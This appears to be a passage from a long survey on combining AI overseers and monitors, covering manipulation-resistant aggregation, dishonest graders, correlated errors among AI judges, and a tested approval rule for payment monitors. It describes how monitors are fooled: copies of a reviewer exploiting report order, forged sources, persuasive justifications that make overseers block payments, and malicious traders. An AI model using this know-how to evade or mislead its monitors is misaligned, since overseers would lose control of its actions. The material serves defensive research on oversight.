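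Moving the estimate a fraction of the way toward a reviewer's report can raise the squared error by at most that fraction. A report can therefore never do more damage than the reviewer's credit allows, and the credit never falls below zero. Over any run, one identity can do net damage of at most *c*/*n*, and *n* identities at most *c*. Copies can't create credit by having one spoil the estimate and another restore it, because the second gains only what the first lost. Resnick and Sami add in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* that a rater who wants as much influence as possible does best to rate honestly.

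Like a limit on log loss, a limit on squared error only loosely limits the number of wrong decisions. If the operator blocks actions whose estimated probability of harm is at least one half, lowering the estimate for a harmful action from 0.51 to 0.49 allows the action but adds only 0.02 to the squared error. Hundreds of such reversals could fit within a damage budget of 10.

### What robustness costs honest reviewers

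The rule also limits the early influence of honest newcomers. Suppose an honest reviewer is always certain and right, and the estimate is 0.5 whenever its turn comes. If the operator guards against 100 identities, the reviewer starts with a credit of 0.1 and needs seven reports to reach full influence. If the operator guards against 10,000, it starts with 0.001 and needs 19 reports.

Early on, the reviewer's credit grows by about half with each correct report, so the number of reports it needs grows with the logarithm of *n*/*c*. Resnick and Sami prove the general version of this. Summed over all the items an honest rater judges, the information the system discards is at most of order

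log(*n*/*c*).

*The information cost of manipulation-resistance in recommender systems* (2008) then proves that no other rule with the same robustness can avoid a loss of this order in the worst case. The proof uses attackers who rate at random. If 1,024 false reviewers decide their verdicts by coin toss, on average one of them will be right about all of the first ten actions. A rule that relies on any reviewer after ten correct verdicts will rely on that one too, so a robust rule has to require a longer record from every reviewer, including the honest ones.

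Resnick and Sami conclude that no useful recommender can resist an unlimited number of false identities. With that many identities, some will match any track record, however long, by guessing, so a system that is robust against all of them must discard everything the honest raters report.

The guarantee also covers only *immediate* damage, the change in the estimate when a report is made, and not the report's effect on later reports. Traders in a market can mislead other traders and then profit from their mistakes. Resnick and Sami consider this danger greater in a recommender system, where attackers can work out in advance how a known algorithm will respond.

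A liar can exploit the order of reports even without misleading anyone. Suppose a copy of reviewer 13 already has full influence and the estimate for each action starts at 0.5. The copy reports first on 40 obviously harmless actions and moves each estimate to 0. It gains 0.25 each time, or 10 in all, although the honest reviewers would have recognized those actions as harmless anyway. It can then report last on ten harmful actions and move each estimate from 1 to 0, losing 1 each time, or 10 in all. By Resnick and Sami's measure the copy has done no net damage, but the panel has allowed ten harmful actions that it would have blocked without the copy.

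An operator can make this much harder by fixing the order of reports and starting from a realistic estimate. If 1% of actions are harmful and the estimate starts at 0.01, an overseer that reports first on a harmless action earns at most 0.0001.

### How DSybil tolerates unlimited identities

Yu, Shi and colleagues, in *DSybil*, describe a recommender that can withstand an unlimited number of false identities over time. This doesn't contradict Resnick and Sami, because DSybil relies on several further assumptions:

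- At most *M* false identities vote on any one item, although different ones may vote on the next.
- A small number of honest voters, called *critical guides*, share the user's taste and between them have voted for a large part of the good items, such as 60%. The smallest number that is enough is the *dimension*, *D*.
- The user reports honestly whether each item was good.
- A reasonable share of the available items is good, and the user needs only some good item, not a verdict on every item.

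DSybil starts every identity with no trust, so an overseer gains nothing just by returning under a new name. If the voters for some item together have enough trust, DSybil recommends that item. Otherwise it recommends an item at random. When a random recommendation turns out to be good, DSybil divides a fixed amount of trust among the item's voters who had none, then doubles the trust of everyone who voted for it. When any recommended item turns out to be bad, its voters lose half their trust.

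The total trust that newcomers can receive from one item is therefore the same whether ten or ten billion of them vote. If an item already had enough trusted support, nobody gains trust from it. This stops false identities from earning credit, as the copy of reviewer 13 did, on items that would have been recommended without them.

Yu and colleagues prove that the expected number of bad recommendations is of order *D* log *M*, and that no algorithm can do better in general. Suppose five guides cover 60% of the good items, half of all items are good, and up to 1,000 honest users vote on an item. The bound is then about 530 bad recommendations if *M* is 10,000 and 1,200 if *M* is ten billion, and it keeps growing without limit as *M* increases.

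DSybil can limit *M* by requiring each voter to solve a one-minute computing puzzle every week once the number of votes becomes suspiciously high. Casting ten billion votes on one item would then take roughly a million hijacked computers. Yu and colleagues tested the system on a year of votes from the news site Digg, where a story had 1,239 honest votes on average. With up to ten billion false votes per story, about 12% of recommendations were bad, or about 4% if the user had been on the system for a month before the attack began.

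A panel's operator can limit *M* more easily, by deciding how many reviewers vote on each action. The last assumption is the hardest to carry over. DSybil would suit a software agent that proposes many patches when only one of them has to run, but it doesn't help with a single proposed deletion, which the operator must either allow or block. Its random recommendations are also dangerous when a bad choice can't be undone.

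Yu and colleagues also show that adding honest voters is a poor defense. If every honest voter had ten exact copies, the bound would fall only by an amount proportional to the logarithm of ten. If each honest voter instead voted on ten times as many items, the bound could fall to about a tenth of its original value. An operator therefore gains more by having an honest reviewer check more actions than by running more copies of it.

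### When the graders lie

Exponential weights, the Influence Limiter and DSybil all need honest reports of what happened. Suppose the operator relies on 100 *graders*, who may be customers, auditors or AI models. Each grader scores all 20 reviewers' verdicts on 100 of the 10,000 actions. Reviewer 7 is wrong about 1% of actions, reviewer 13 is wrong about 10%, and the other reviewers do worse. Ten of the graders secretly favor reviewer 13, and they always mark it right and every other reviewer wrong.

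| | Errors on the 9,000 honestly graded actions | Errors reported on the other 1,000 | Total reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 7 | 90 | 1,000 | 1,090 |
| Reviewer 13 | 900 | 0 | 900 |

Exponential weights therefore moves its weight towards reviewer 13. The regret theorem still holds for the reported losses, but on the honestly graded actions, following reviewer 13 leads to 810 more errors than following reviewer 7.

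Christiano (2017), in *Manipulation-resistant Online Learning*, addresses this problem for online services that learn from their users' feedback. Each decision is made for one *user*, whose identity the learner knows beforehand and who reports the loss afterwards. Some unknown set *H* of users is honest, and the rest may coordinate and report anything. For the panel, the graders are the users and the reviewers are the experts. Regret now counts only the actions that members of *H* graded:

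regret(*H*) = *L*(*H*) − min(*L*₁(*H*), …, *L*₂₀(*H*)).

The learner doesn't receive *H* as an input, so Christiano bounds this regret for every set of users at once. The members of *H* need not be honest in any deeper sense. *H* could be the customers who worry most about data loss, and the same run of the algorithm would also serve those who worry most about delay.

The earlier construction for overseers that abstain gives such a guarantee if we pair each reviewer with each possible set of graders instead of each type of action. There are 20 × 2¹⁰⁰ pairs, but the logarithm of that number is only about 72, so the regret bound for every set is about 601. With ten times as many actions per grader, the bound rises to about 1,900, while the ten dishonest graders could cause up to 8,100 extra errors under ordinary exponential weights.

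No computer could list all those pairs. Christiano instead gives each reviewer a second learning algorithm, which decides how much the reviewer should take part for each grader. The argument has three steps:

1. The second algorithm chooses when a reviewer takes part so as to maximize the reviewer's advantage over the aggregator. The advantage is nearly as large as if the reviewer had taken part exactly when a member of *H* was grading.
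2. By the guarantee for overseers that abstain, no reviewer can do much better than the aggregator on the actions where it takes part.
3. Therefore no reviewer can do much better than the aggregator on the actions that members of *H* graded.

Let *k* be the number of decisions per user and α the fraction of users who are dishonest. Christiano's simplest version has a total regret of order √(*T*(*D*ₕ + ln *N*)), where *D*ₕ is the number of dishonest users. With *U* users, *T* is *kU* and *D*ₕ is α*U*. If ln *N* is small by comparison, dividing by *U* gives an average regret per user of order

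√(*k*α).

Leaving constants aside, if 10% of graders are dishonest and each grades 100 actions, this is about 3.2 extra errors per grader, or 3.2% of decisions. If each grades 10,000 actions, it is about 32 extra errors, or 0.3% of decisions. If each grades only one, it is 32% of decisions, so the guarantee offers little protection.

The bound is even weaker if the operator consults only one reviewer per action, because graders can then score only that reviewer. In that case, Christiano's guarantee is not useful until the number of decisions per grader exceeds the number of reviewers. By then, each grader's reports alone would be nearly enough to find a good reviewer. Christiano proves that this limitation is inherent.

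### Knowing who is related to whom

A service often knows something about how its users are connected. For example, the friends of honest people on a social network are probably honest more often than users in general. Christiano represents this knowledge as a graph and replaces α with α_*E*, the fraction of honest users' links that lead to dishonest ones. The bound per user is then on the order of √(*k*α_*E*), which can be meaningful after a single decision.

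The full theorem contains another term that matters for small groups. If each user has *d* links, the bound is of order

√(*k*(α_*E* + (ln *d*)/*d*)).

Suppose 10% of users are dishonest but only 1% of honest users' links lead to them. Again ignoring constants, the bound for one decision per user falls from 0.32 errors without the graph to 0.24 with 100 links per user and 0.13 with 1,000. With ten links, the extra term alone is 0.23, more than α, so the graph doesn't improve the bound.

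For AI graders, the links could connect models from the same company or with the same base model. This suits the problem of copies because a dishonest grader's copies would be linked mostly to one another. But a panel of 100 graders from ten companies has about ten links per grader, too few for the theorem to help. The theorem would be more useful to a service with thousands of graders.

### A community that chooses whom to trust

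*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2014) addresses the related problem of whether to deal with another party at all. Members of a community receive proposals to interact with one another or with a resource such as a merchant, and they learn a proposal's payoff only if they accept it. A development team might similarly decide which overseers to rely on by pooling reports with other teams.

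The protocol keeps the honest members' total payoff close to what they would have earned by dealing only with each other, again for every honest set at once. The shortfall is of order ∛(*NT*²) for *N* members and *T* interactions. With an average of *k* interactions per member, each dishonest member adds a loss of order *k*^(2/3), and Christiano proves that a loss of order √*k* is unavoidable. When *k* is 1,000, these losses are about 100 and 32 units, ignoring constants. The unavoidable loss arises because the honest members need to gather enough evidence to tell who is dishonest.

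The published version, *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems* (2016), emphasizes that the protocol works even if most members are malicious. In the earlier version, Christiano notes that the protocol only filters proposals and doesn't find the best one, that it handles one interaction at a time, and that honest members may gain by departing from it.

### Where graders differ from users

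In Christiano's marketplace, the guarantee can ignore dishonest users because the recommendations they receive can harm only them. With AI overseers, however, an action scored by a dishonest grader can harm other people, such as a customer whose data it deletes. In the example, the guarantee for honest graders covers 9,000 actions and leaves the other 1,000 unprotected.

Assigning graders at random wouldn't solve this. The aggregator knows who will grade an action before it decides, and may rely on different reviewers depending on the grader. The ten dishonest graders could therefore teach it to follow reviewer 13 on exactly the actions they grade. With random audits, errors on checked actions are representative of the rest, but here the aggregator's decision depends on who does the checking.

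Dishonest graders can also add more regret by using copies. Ten dishonest graders who each score 100 actions add regret of order √(10,000 × 10), or about 316. If the same coalition uses a new identity for each of its 1,000 reports, the added regret is of order √(10,000 × 1,000), or about 3,162. The operator therefore needs to have each grader build a long record and let newcomers grade very little.

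Calling a grader "honest" also assumes more than calling a customer honest. Customers usually know whether a purchase satisfied them, but an AI grader may sincerely report that a sabotaged patch is safe. If all the members of *H* make this mistake, the aggregator can have low regret as measured by their reports and still allow the patch.

### False reports against a guaranteed limit on harm

A guarantee that limits the rate of harm directly, like Overman and Bayati's, also depends on who reports the harm. *With a Little Help From My Friends* (De Toni, Consonni and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar guarantee for video recommendations. The system gives each video a risk score for each user and removes the videos above a threshold. It sets the threshold from users' "Not Interested" reports, so that the expected share of unwanted videos stays below a target.

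The study used data from the video platform Kuaishou to simulate users who coordinated their reports. A group of about 40, or 1% of the users, reduced the quality of other users' recommendations by up to 20% on nDCG, a standard measure of how well a ranking puts relevant items first. In this worst case, the attackers reported at most 1% of the videos they saw.

The attack worked because the group chose to report the videos with the lowest risk scores. The system removes the riskiest videos first, so to remove the reported ones it had to tighten the threshold until it had also removed many videos that other users wanted. It filled the gaps with videos people had already watched, which made up as much as 80% of recommendations in one test.

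Choosing the right videos to report requires access to the platform's internal risk scores, which ordinary users don't have. When 0.2% of users each reported a tenth of the videos they saw, quality fell by about 10% if they knew the scores and by about 2% if they reported the most-liked videos instead. The attackers also couldn't suppress a chosen category. Reporting videos from one category had about the same effect on its visibility as reporting the same number of videos at random.

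The limit on unwanted videos held under the attack. De Toni and colleagues prove that false reports use up part of the permitted risk. If the target is 2% and 1% of users mark everything as unwanted, the other users' share of unwanted videos must fall to about 1%. The limit becomes stricter, and recommendation quality, which the guarantee doesn't cover, gets worse.

The same attack would work on the method of Overman and Bayati. Suppose the target is 5% and dishonest graders report harm on more than 5% of all actions, including fallback actions. The conservatism level then rises without limit, and the agent eventually always uses the fallback.

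De Toni and colleagues say coordinated behavior can only strengthen the formal guarantee, but this depends on attackers over-reporting harm. A group that stays silent about harm loosens the limit, just as auditors who miss harms do. If half of an operator's randomly assigned graders never report harm, a 5% target allows harm on 10% of actions.

De Toni and colleagues propose countering the attack by setting a separate threshold for each user, which reduced its effect in their tests. This works for videos because each user's reports then mainly affect that user's own recommendations. A software agent's action can affect many people at once, so an operator has to make a single decision about whether it runs, rather than one for each grader.

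## Overseers that fail together

The regret proofs don't assume that overseers err independently, so the bounds hold however correlated their errors are. But correlated errors undermine the hope behind premise 4, that a large enough panel will contain a good overseer or make up for the lack of one. Suppose each of the 20 reviewers is wrong about 500 of the 10,000 actions. If they err independently, a simple majority vote will almost certainly be right about every action. If all 20 are wrong about the same 500 actions, any weighted vote will be wrong about those 500. The theorem gives the same limit in both cases, about 622 errors.

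Averaging scores doesn't help either. It worked in the earlier example because each of the three reviewers was wrong about a different third of the actions. If all three are wrong about the same third, their average is wrong about it too.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, states that if all the models in a group fail together on a share β of cases, no vote, weighting or other rule that picks one of their answers can be right more than 1 − β of the time. Chen gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, and all 67 failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2%. No such rule could therefore have solved more than 94.8%. The best single model solved 83.6%.

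In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered 98.4% of the questions correctly, but the best model scored 90.5% and the majority vote scored 84.3%. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A regret guarantee would bring an aggregator close to the best model's 90.5%, but it wouldn't cover the remaining eight points, because gaining those requires knowing which model to trust on each question.

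### The effective number of overseers

Let ρ be the correlation between two overseers' errors. It is 0 if one overseer's error gives no information about whether the other is wrong, and 1 if they are always wrong together. The *effective number of overseers* is

*N*_eff = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ).

The formula comes from the variance of the share of the panel that is wrong about a randomly chosen action. If *N* independent overseers each err with probability *p*, this variance is *p*(1 − *p*)/*N*. If every pair of overseers' errors has correlation ρ, the variance is 1 + (*N* − 1)ρ times as large. The effective number is how many independent overseers would give the same variance. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) traces the formula to the statistician Leslie Kish's 1965 work on surveys, in which the same effect means that five people from one household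 give a pollster less information than five strangers do.

The same formula can be written as 1 / (ρ + (1 − ρ)/*N*). The denominator is at least ρ, so for any positive correlation the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ. At a correlation of 0.4, 20 reviewers are equivalent to about 2.3 independent ones, and a million are equivalent to at most 2.5.

Several studies from 2026 measured this for AI judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* used models from seven families. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) gave five small open models two prompts each and also tested a trio of leading models from different companies. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check product labels for online shops.

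| Panel | Overseers | Average ρ | Effective number | Limit (1/ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine judges from seven families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Five open models, two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| 21 combinations of model and prompt | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 1.8 |

An effective number of 2.2 describes how much the share of wrong votes varies, so it does not mean that two judges could replace the nine. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim warn that the effective number doesn't predict the accuracy of a majority vote. The panel in *SynthAVE* had an effective number of only 2.6 and still did better than any of its members.

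A low effective number of votes means that agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items in the main test, whereas independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. An operator who lets unanimously approved actions skip further checks would therefore miss many of the errors that most need catching.

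The same study tried weighting each judge's vote by its measured accuracy. On one language inference test this scored 77.7%, the same as a plain majority vote, while the best judge scored 84.2%. With the right answer revealed after each of the 1,000 items, exponential weights would have been guaranteed an expected score of at least 80.9%, because its regret bound allows only about 33 more expected errors than the best judge makes. It concentrates weight on the best judge, so shared errors don't weaken the guarantee, but it also gains little from the other eight. If the judges had the same individual accuracy but made independent errors, a simple majority would have scored about 92%.

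### A market of identical traders

Traders in a market could in principle do more than vote, because they see a price and can respond to it. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) tested markets in which every trader was a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The markets used Hanson's logarithmic market maker with *b* = 100 and questions from TruthfulQA, each with one right and one wrong answer.

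Ten traders took turns in random order over three rounds. Each saw the current price, then gave an answer and a confidence. A trader bet only if its confidence was above the price of its answer, and it staked a share of its money equal to the difference. Traders kept their winnings from one question to the next, across 50 questions, so those with better records could move the price further.

The correlation between two honest traders' errors was about 0.70, which makes ten of them equivalent to about 1.4 independent traders. This effective number stayed between 1.41 and 1.48 as traders were added. Adding traders did not improve accuracy, which was 67.6% with five traders, 68.0% with ten, 66.0% with 20 and 69.6% with 40, compared with 70.2% for a single copy working alone. These differences are within the margins of error. Moving money to the traders with the best records could achieve little,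 because the copies differed only by chance.

Begin and colleagues attribute most of the correlation to *preference optimization*, a stage of training in which a model sees pairs of answers and learns to favor the preferred one. They compared published versions of the same models from before and after this stage. The correlation between copies rose from 0.56 to 0.80 for the 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and from 0.47 to 0.75 for the 70-billion-parameter version. In a third pair of models it rose even more, from 0.18 to 0.64, but the earlier version answered only 54% of two-option questions correctly, so many of its errors may have been close to random.

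These figures compare copies of the same model, which can differ only because each samples its words at random, so a high correlation partly means that the model answers consistently. Preference optimization also made the larger Tülu model more accurate, from 67.9% to 78.1%. When the experimenters made Llama's sampling much more random, the effective number of ten copies rose to 3.4, but accuracy fell to 61.9%. An operator who judged panels by effective number alone would have chosen the noisier panel.

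It is less clear whether preference training also makes *different* models err together. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim fine-tuned three open models as judges with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, and gave each model two prompts. The average correlation among the six judges fell from 0.17 to 0.15. They conclude that preference training alone doesn't explain why leading models share so many errors.

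Mixing model families lowered the correlation in Begin and colleagues' tests. Across four families of similar size, the correlation averaged 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between different models. At 0.40, ten traders are worth about 2.2 independent ones, but this would take ten different families. With five copies each of Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, 20 of the 45 pairs are still copies of the same model, and the average correlations give an effective number of about 1.9. Assigning ten copies of Llama different roles, such as skeptic or domain expert, gave a slightly higher effective number, 2.05, without lowering accuracy.

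The experimenters also replaced some traders with malicious ones instructed to work out the truth and bet against it. For comparison, they ran a debate in which each agent read the others' answers and reasons before answering again.

| Honest and malicious agents | Market accuracy | Debate accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 9 honest, 1 malicious | 67.6% | 74.0% |
| 5 honest, 5 malicious | 59.2% | 67.3% |
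| 2 honest, 8 malicious | 58.8% | 50.0% |
| 1 honest, 9 malicious | 59.6% | 44.0% |

Debate did better than the market when at least half of the agents were honest, and worse when most were malicious. A likely reason is that misleading arguments can persuade honest agents in a debate, while traders in the market see only a price. Even so, all of these markets were less accurate than a single honest copy.

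Market accuracy rose to between 75% and 77% when the malicious traders skipped bets against a true answer whose price was already above 0.65. Begin and colleagues call this self-deterrence because such bets are expensive. But the experimenters imposed the rule on the traders, and a malicious overseer that prioritizes a wrong price over profit has no reason to follow it.

### Different models, similar errors

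*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of shared errors. It covers 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard, and 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions from Stanford's HELM leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. If they had picked wrong answers at random, they would have agreed 13% and 33% of the time, respectively.

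Unlike ρ, this measure shows how often two wrong answers match, not how often two models are wrong about the same question. For reviewers that can only allow or block, two wrong verdicts always match, so the figure would be 100% even if their errors were independent. The result matters for oversight because it suggests that models share specific misconceptions, rather than just getting the same hard questions wrong.

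When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer more often if they came from the same company, by about 7 percentage points on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 2 on Helm. Accuracy had a larger effect on Helm. According to the study's regression, two models from different companies that are both one standard deviation more accurate than average give the same answer about 74% of the time when both are wrong. Choosing the most accurate overseers can therefore mean choosing ones that share more of their remaining errors.

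Company names are also an unreliable guide to independence. On Helm, a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues know of no public link between them. An operator who divides starting weights by company to guard against copies might give two such models separate shares.

Shared errors can also lead an overseer to overrate the system it checks. Kim and colleagues used some models as judges that marked an answer right if it matched their own. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, particularly those from the same company, because they marked shared mistakes as right. A software agent and a reviewer built on related models could have the same problem, and adding reviewers of the same kind would not reveal it.

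Hossain, Yousefi and Lim found a similar pattern among leading models. Their trio of models from three companies was right about 92% of the time on RewardBench, a test in which a judge picks the better of two responses. But its members made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models. The average correlation between a leading model and a small open one was only 0.07.

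Adding five small open models to six leading ones doubled the effective number, from 1.9 to 3.8. But the majority of this mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the majority of the trio. On a second test, about the safety of responses, the mixed panel did better, at 71.3% compared with 68.0% for the trio. Weaker overseers make more errors than stronger ones, as well as different errors.

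Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the exact trade-off for two overseers. If they miss shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the harmful actions, they both miss a share

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

Suppose two reviewers from one family each miss 10% of harmful actions and their errors have a correlation of 0.36. Then 4.2% of harmful actions get past both, compared with 1% if their errors were independent. Replacing one of them with an equally good reviewer from another family, whose errors have a correlation of 0.26 with the remaining reviewer's, lowers this to 3.3%. If the new reviewer misses 15% instead of 10%, 4.3% get past both, which is no improvement on the original pair.

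The two correlations in this example are averages that Gorbett and colleagues measured, one for pairs of overseers from the same model family and one for pairs from different families. Their overseers were simple classifiers that used the internal activations of 15 open models to judge whether a claim was true. With one type of classifier, both overseers in a pair accepted 9.8% of false claims when they came from the same family and 8.9% when they came from different families. With another type, same-family pairs had the lower rate, at 8.4% compared with 8.9%.

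### Why pairs are not enough

An average correlation describes pairs, while the aggregator's mistakes depend on larger groups. Suppose three reviewers are each wrong about 1,000 of the 10,000 actions, and each pair is wrong together about 300. Every correlation is then 0.22, and the effective number is about 2.1. These facts are compatible with very different panels:

| | Shared errors coincide | Shared errors are spread out |
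|---|---|---|
| All three wrong | 300 | 0 |
| Exactly two wrong | 0 | 900 |
| Exactly one wrong | 2,100 | 1,200 |
| Errors by majority vote | 300 | 900 |

In the left column, a majority vote does as well as any rule that follows at least one reviewer. In the right column, the majority makes three times as many errors, even though at least one reviewer is always right. If those errors are all harmful actions that reviewers failed to notice, letting any single objection block an action would prevent them all.

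Chen proves that with three or more models, error rates and pairwise correlations are not enough to determine how often all of them are wrong. In the mathematics test, standard statistical models fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted that all 67 models would fail on 2.1% to 2.3% of the problems, less than half of the 5.2% that Chen observed. The exact ratio is uncertain because every model failed on only 17 problems.

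Hossain, Yousefi and Lim found that when errors are concentrated in one vulnerable subgroup of judges, the average correlation between judges can fall even as majority decisions get worse.

An operator can measure joint failures directly by giving the whole panel harmful test actions and counting those that every overseer misses. This takes many tests. When Chen gave 52 models 130 science questions, at least one model answered each question correctly, but the true rate of joint failure could still be as high as about 3%. The test format also matters. When Chen asked 79 such questions without answer options, all the models got the same ten wrong, although at least one model had answered each of the 79 correctly in multiple-choice form.

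### Listing which overseers can fail together

In *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, Zanolini (2026) replaces the average with a list of the sets of overseers that may all be wrong at once. The idea comes from distributed computing, where engineers design systems that keep working when several machines fail together. An approval rule is *safe* if it never lets a harmful action run, and *live* if it never blocks a good one. From this list, one can work out whether any rule is both safe and live.

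Such a rule exists exactly when no two sets on the list together include every overseer. To see why, suppose two sets, *F* and *G*, together include every overseer.

1. On a good action, the members of *F* wrongly vote to block. The others, who all belong to *G*, vote to allow.
2. On a harmful action, those same members of *G* wrongly vote to allow, and everyone else votes to block.
3. The votes are identical in both cases, so any rule gets one of them wrong.

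The *kernel rule* works if no two sets on the list together include every overseer. It allows an action only if the overseers that vote for it don't all belong to one listed set. A harmful action can't pass, because only members of the failing set would vote for it. A good action always passes, because every overseer outside the failing set votes for it. Those overseers can't all belong to one listed set, since that set and the failing set would then include everyone.

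A grid shows how this differs from counting votes. Suppose nine overseers check payments. They come from three model families, and within each family one overseer reads the supplier's invoice, one the company's own vendor record and one the supplier's web portal. An attacker can mislead every overseer of one family and every reader of one source at the same time. If the attacker chooses family A and the invoice, the verdicts are:

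| | Invoice | Vendor record | Portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family A | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Family B | wrong | right | right |
| Family C | wrong | right | right |

Five of the nine are wrong, so a majority vote pays a fraudulent invoice. Requiring six approvals would stop the fraud, but the same attack could then block a correct payment, which would get only four. The kernel rule rejects the five approvals because they all come from one family or one source, and accepts the four because they come from two families and two sources.

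### What learned weights cannot do

No choice of weights solves the problem on this grid. To be safe, a weighted vote needs a threshold above the weight of every set of overseers that may fail together. To be live, it needs the remaining overseers to reach that threshold. Both are possible only if each such set has less than half of the total weight. Each overseer is wrong in five of the nine possible attacks, so the sets that fail have on average five-ninths of the total weight, whatever the weights are. At least one set therefore has five-ninths or more.

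Weighted votes do work on some larger grids. With four families and four sources, an attack that takes one family and one source controls seven of the 16 overseers. A rule that requires eight approvals is then both safe and live, because those seven can't reach eight alone and the other nine can. With four families and three sources, the same attack takes six of the 12 overseers, exactly half, and again no weighted vote works, although the kernel rule does.

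This limits every aggregator that learns only how much to trust each overseer, including exponential weights, the betting rule for strategic overseers and a market that weights beliefs by wealth. Suppose the attacker chooses one of the nine attacks at random for each of 10,000 actions. Each overseer misjudges about 5,556 actions on average, and so does an aggregator that draws one overseer at random by weight. The aggregator's regret is small, as the theorem guarantees, even though it misjudges more than half the actions. The kernel rule judges every action correctly using the same votes.

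The theorem still applies if the operator adds the kernel rule to the panel as a tenth overseer, whose verdict depends on the other nine. Exponential weights then makes at most about 107 errors on average. To do this, the operator must know the right sets in advance, or at least have a few candidate lists to try.

An operator with no list could instead learn whether to allow or block for each of the 512 possible patterns of nine votes. Running exponential weights separately for each pattern gives a total regret of at most about 1,332 against the best fixed rule of any kind. That is far better than 5,556, but the approach doesn't scale, because twenty reviewers have over a million voting patterns and 10,000 actions would leave nearly all of them unseen.

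### A test on payments

Zanolini tested the theory with twelve overseers built from four small open models, each reading the same three sources. Every overseer checked whether a fictional payment matched its source and also read a short justification written by the paying agent. The attacks falsified or planted material in one source, or put persuasive text in the justification.

Zanolini *pre-registered* the study, fixing the hypotheses and success criteria before running it. A pilot put all the observed failures into one list, and two sets on that list included all twelve overseers. By the theorem, no rule could then be both safe and live.

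The pilot also showed that the two kinds of error had different causes. Attacks that made overseers approve a fraud worked through a source and affected only the four overseers that read it. Attacks that made overseers block a correct payment worked mainly through the justification and affected eight to ten overseers across several families and all three sources. An attack that can only block payments doesn't help get a fraud approved, so Zanolini separated the failures into two lists.

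The new condition is that a set of overseers that may wrongly allow and a set that may wrongly block must never together include every overseer. Suppose a panel has two language models and one *rule engine*, a fixed program that compares account numbers and amounts, and each reads a different record. If persuasive text makes both models block a correct payment, only the engine allows it. To be live, the rule for combining votes must then accept the engine's vote alone. But an attacker who forges the engine's record could then get a fraud approved by that one vote.

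If frauds work through only one source at a time, a safe rule is to approve a payment when the overseers that approve it have read at least two sources. Zanolini tested this rule on 6,560 new cases in a second pre-registered study. On attacks held back for testing, it blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best counting rule, which weights each overseer by its accuracy on earlier cases, blocked 7.4%. Both approved 0.1% of frauds. A plain majority approved no frauds but blocked 57.1% of correct payments, most of which were under attack.

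The worst-case test failed. One attack made ten of the twelve overseers block correct payments, and the other two both read the invoice. A forged invoice could have led those two to approve a fraud, so no rule for combining the twelve could be both safe and live against every measured attack. Zanolini had decided in advance to report this outcome as a negative result, and did so.

A second panel, also planned in advance, added a rule engine that read the vendor record. The attack then left approvals from two sources, and the worst-case condition held for every measured attack. The two-source rule blocked 0.6% of correct payments on this panel, compared with 5.8% for the best counting rule. Some weighted vote would also have met the condition, so this panel, unlike the grid, doesn't demonstrate the gap between weighted votes and other rules.

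Persuasion does not affect the engine, but a forged record can still mislead it. Zanolini calculates that a system needs three such engines on three independent records to stay live against an attacker who forges one record and persuades every language model. For payments, those three engines would be enough without any AI. The case for AI overseers rests on actions that have no fields to compare, such as messages or changes to code, and the study did not test these.

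Stronger models changed the second list more than the first. In tests that were not pre-registered, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon ignored nearly all the persuasive text written for the small models, but a forged source still misled every model that read it. For example, three strong models that read the same forged invoice will all approve it. A panel of code reviewers may therefore benefit more from giving some reviewers the test results and others the original request than from using a different company's model for each reviewer.

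### What each measure leaves out

In Zanolini's second study, the correlation between two overseers on ordinary cases did not predict whether they would fail together under attack (rank correlation −0.11 across 66 pairs). Failing together had a rank correlation of 0.70 with reading the same source and 0.01 with belonging to the same model family. The average correlation is more useful for deciding whether another overseer of the same kind is worth adding when nobody is attacking.

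An operator can use a list of joint failures to choose a rule, but building the list requires known answers and many attacks. Gorbett and colleagues describe a check that finds some shared errors without known answers. The operator asks each overseer about a claim and its opposite, such as whether one number is larger or smaller than another. If two overseers accept both claims, they must share an error. Depending on the type of overseer, the check caught between 5% and 78% of the false claims that both accepted. In the remaining cases, at least one overseer also rejected the true claim, so its answers were consistent and looked the same as correct ones.

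The list also covers only attacks that someone has tried. When Zanolini reused 18 persuasive texts from the pilot, one of them made nine overseers block correct payments. The second study had not found this set of nine. The two-source rule would still have approved those payments, because the three remaining overseers each read a different source.

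## What combining AI judges and monitors has achieved in experiments

*Online Mixture of Experts* (Liu and Etesami, NeurIPS 2025) tested whether an aggregator can learn which models to trust. It combined majority voting with online learning and applied this method to language models that answered one question after another. Most experiments with groups of AI models don't test this kind of learning, because they apply a fixed voting rule to a fixed set of questions.

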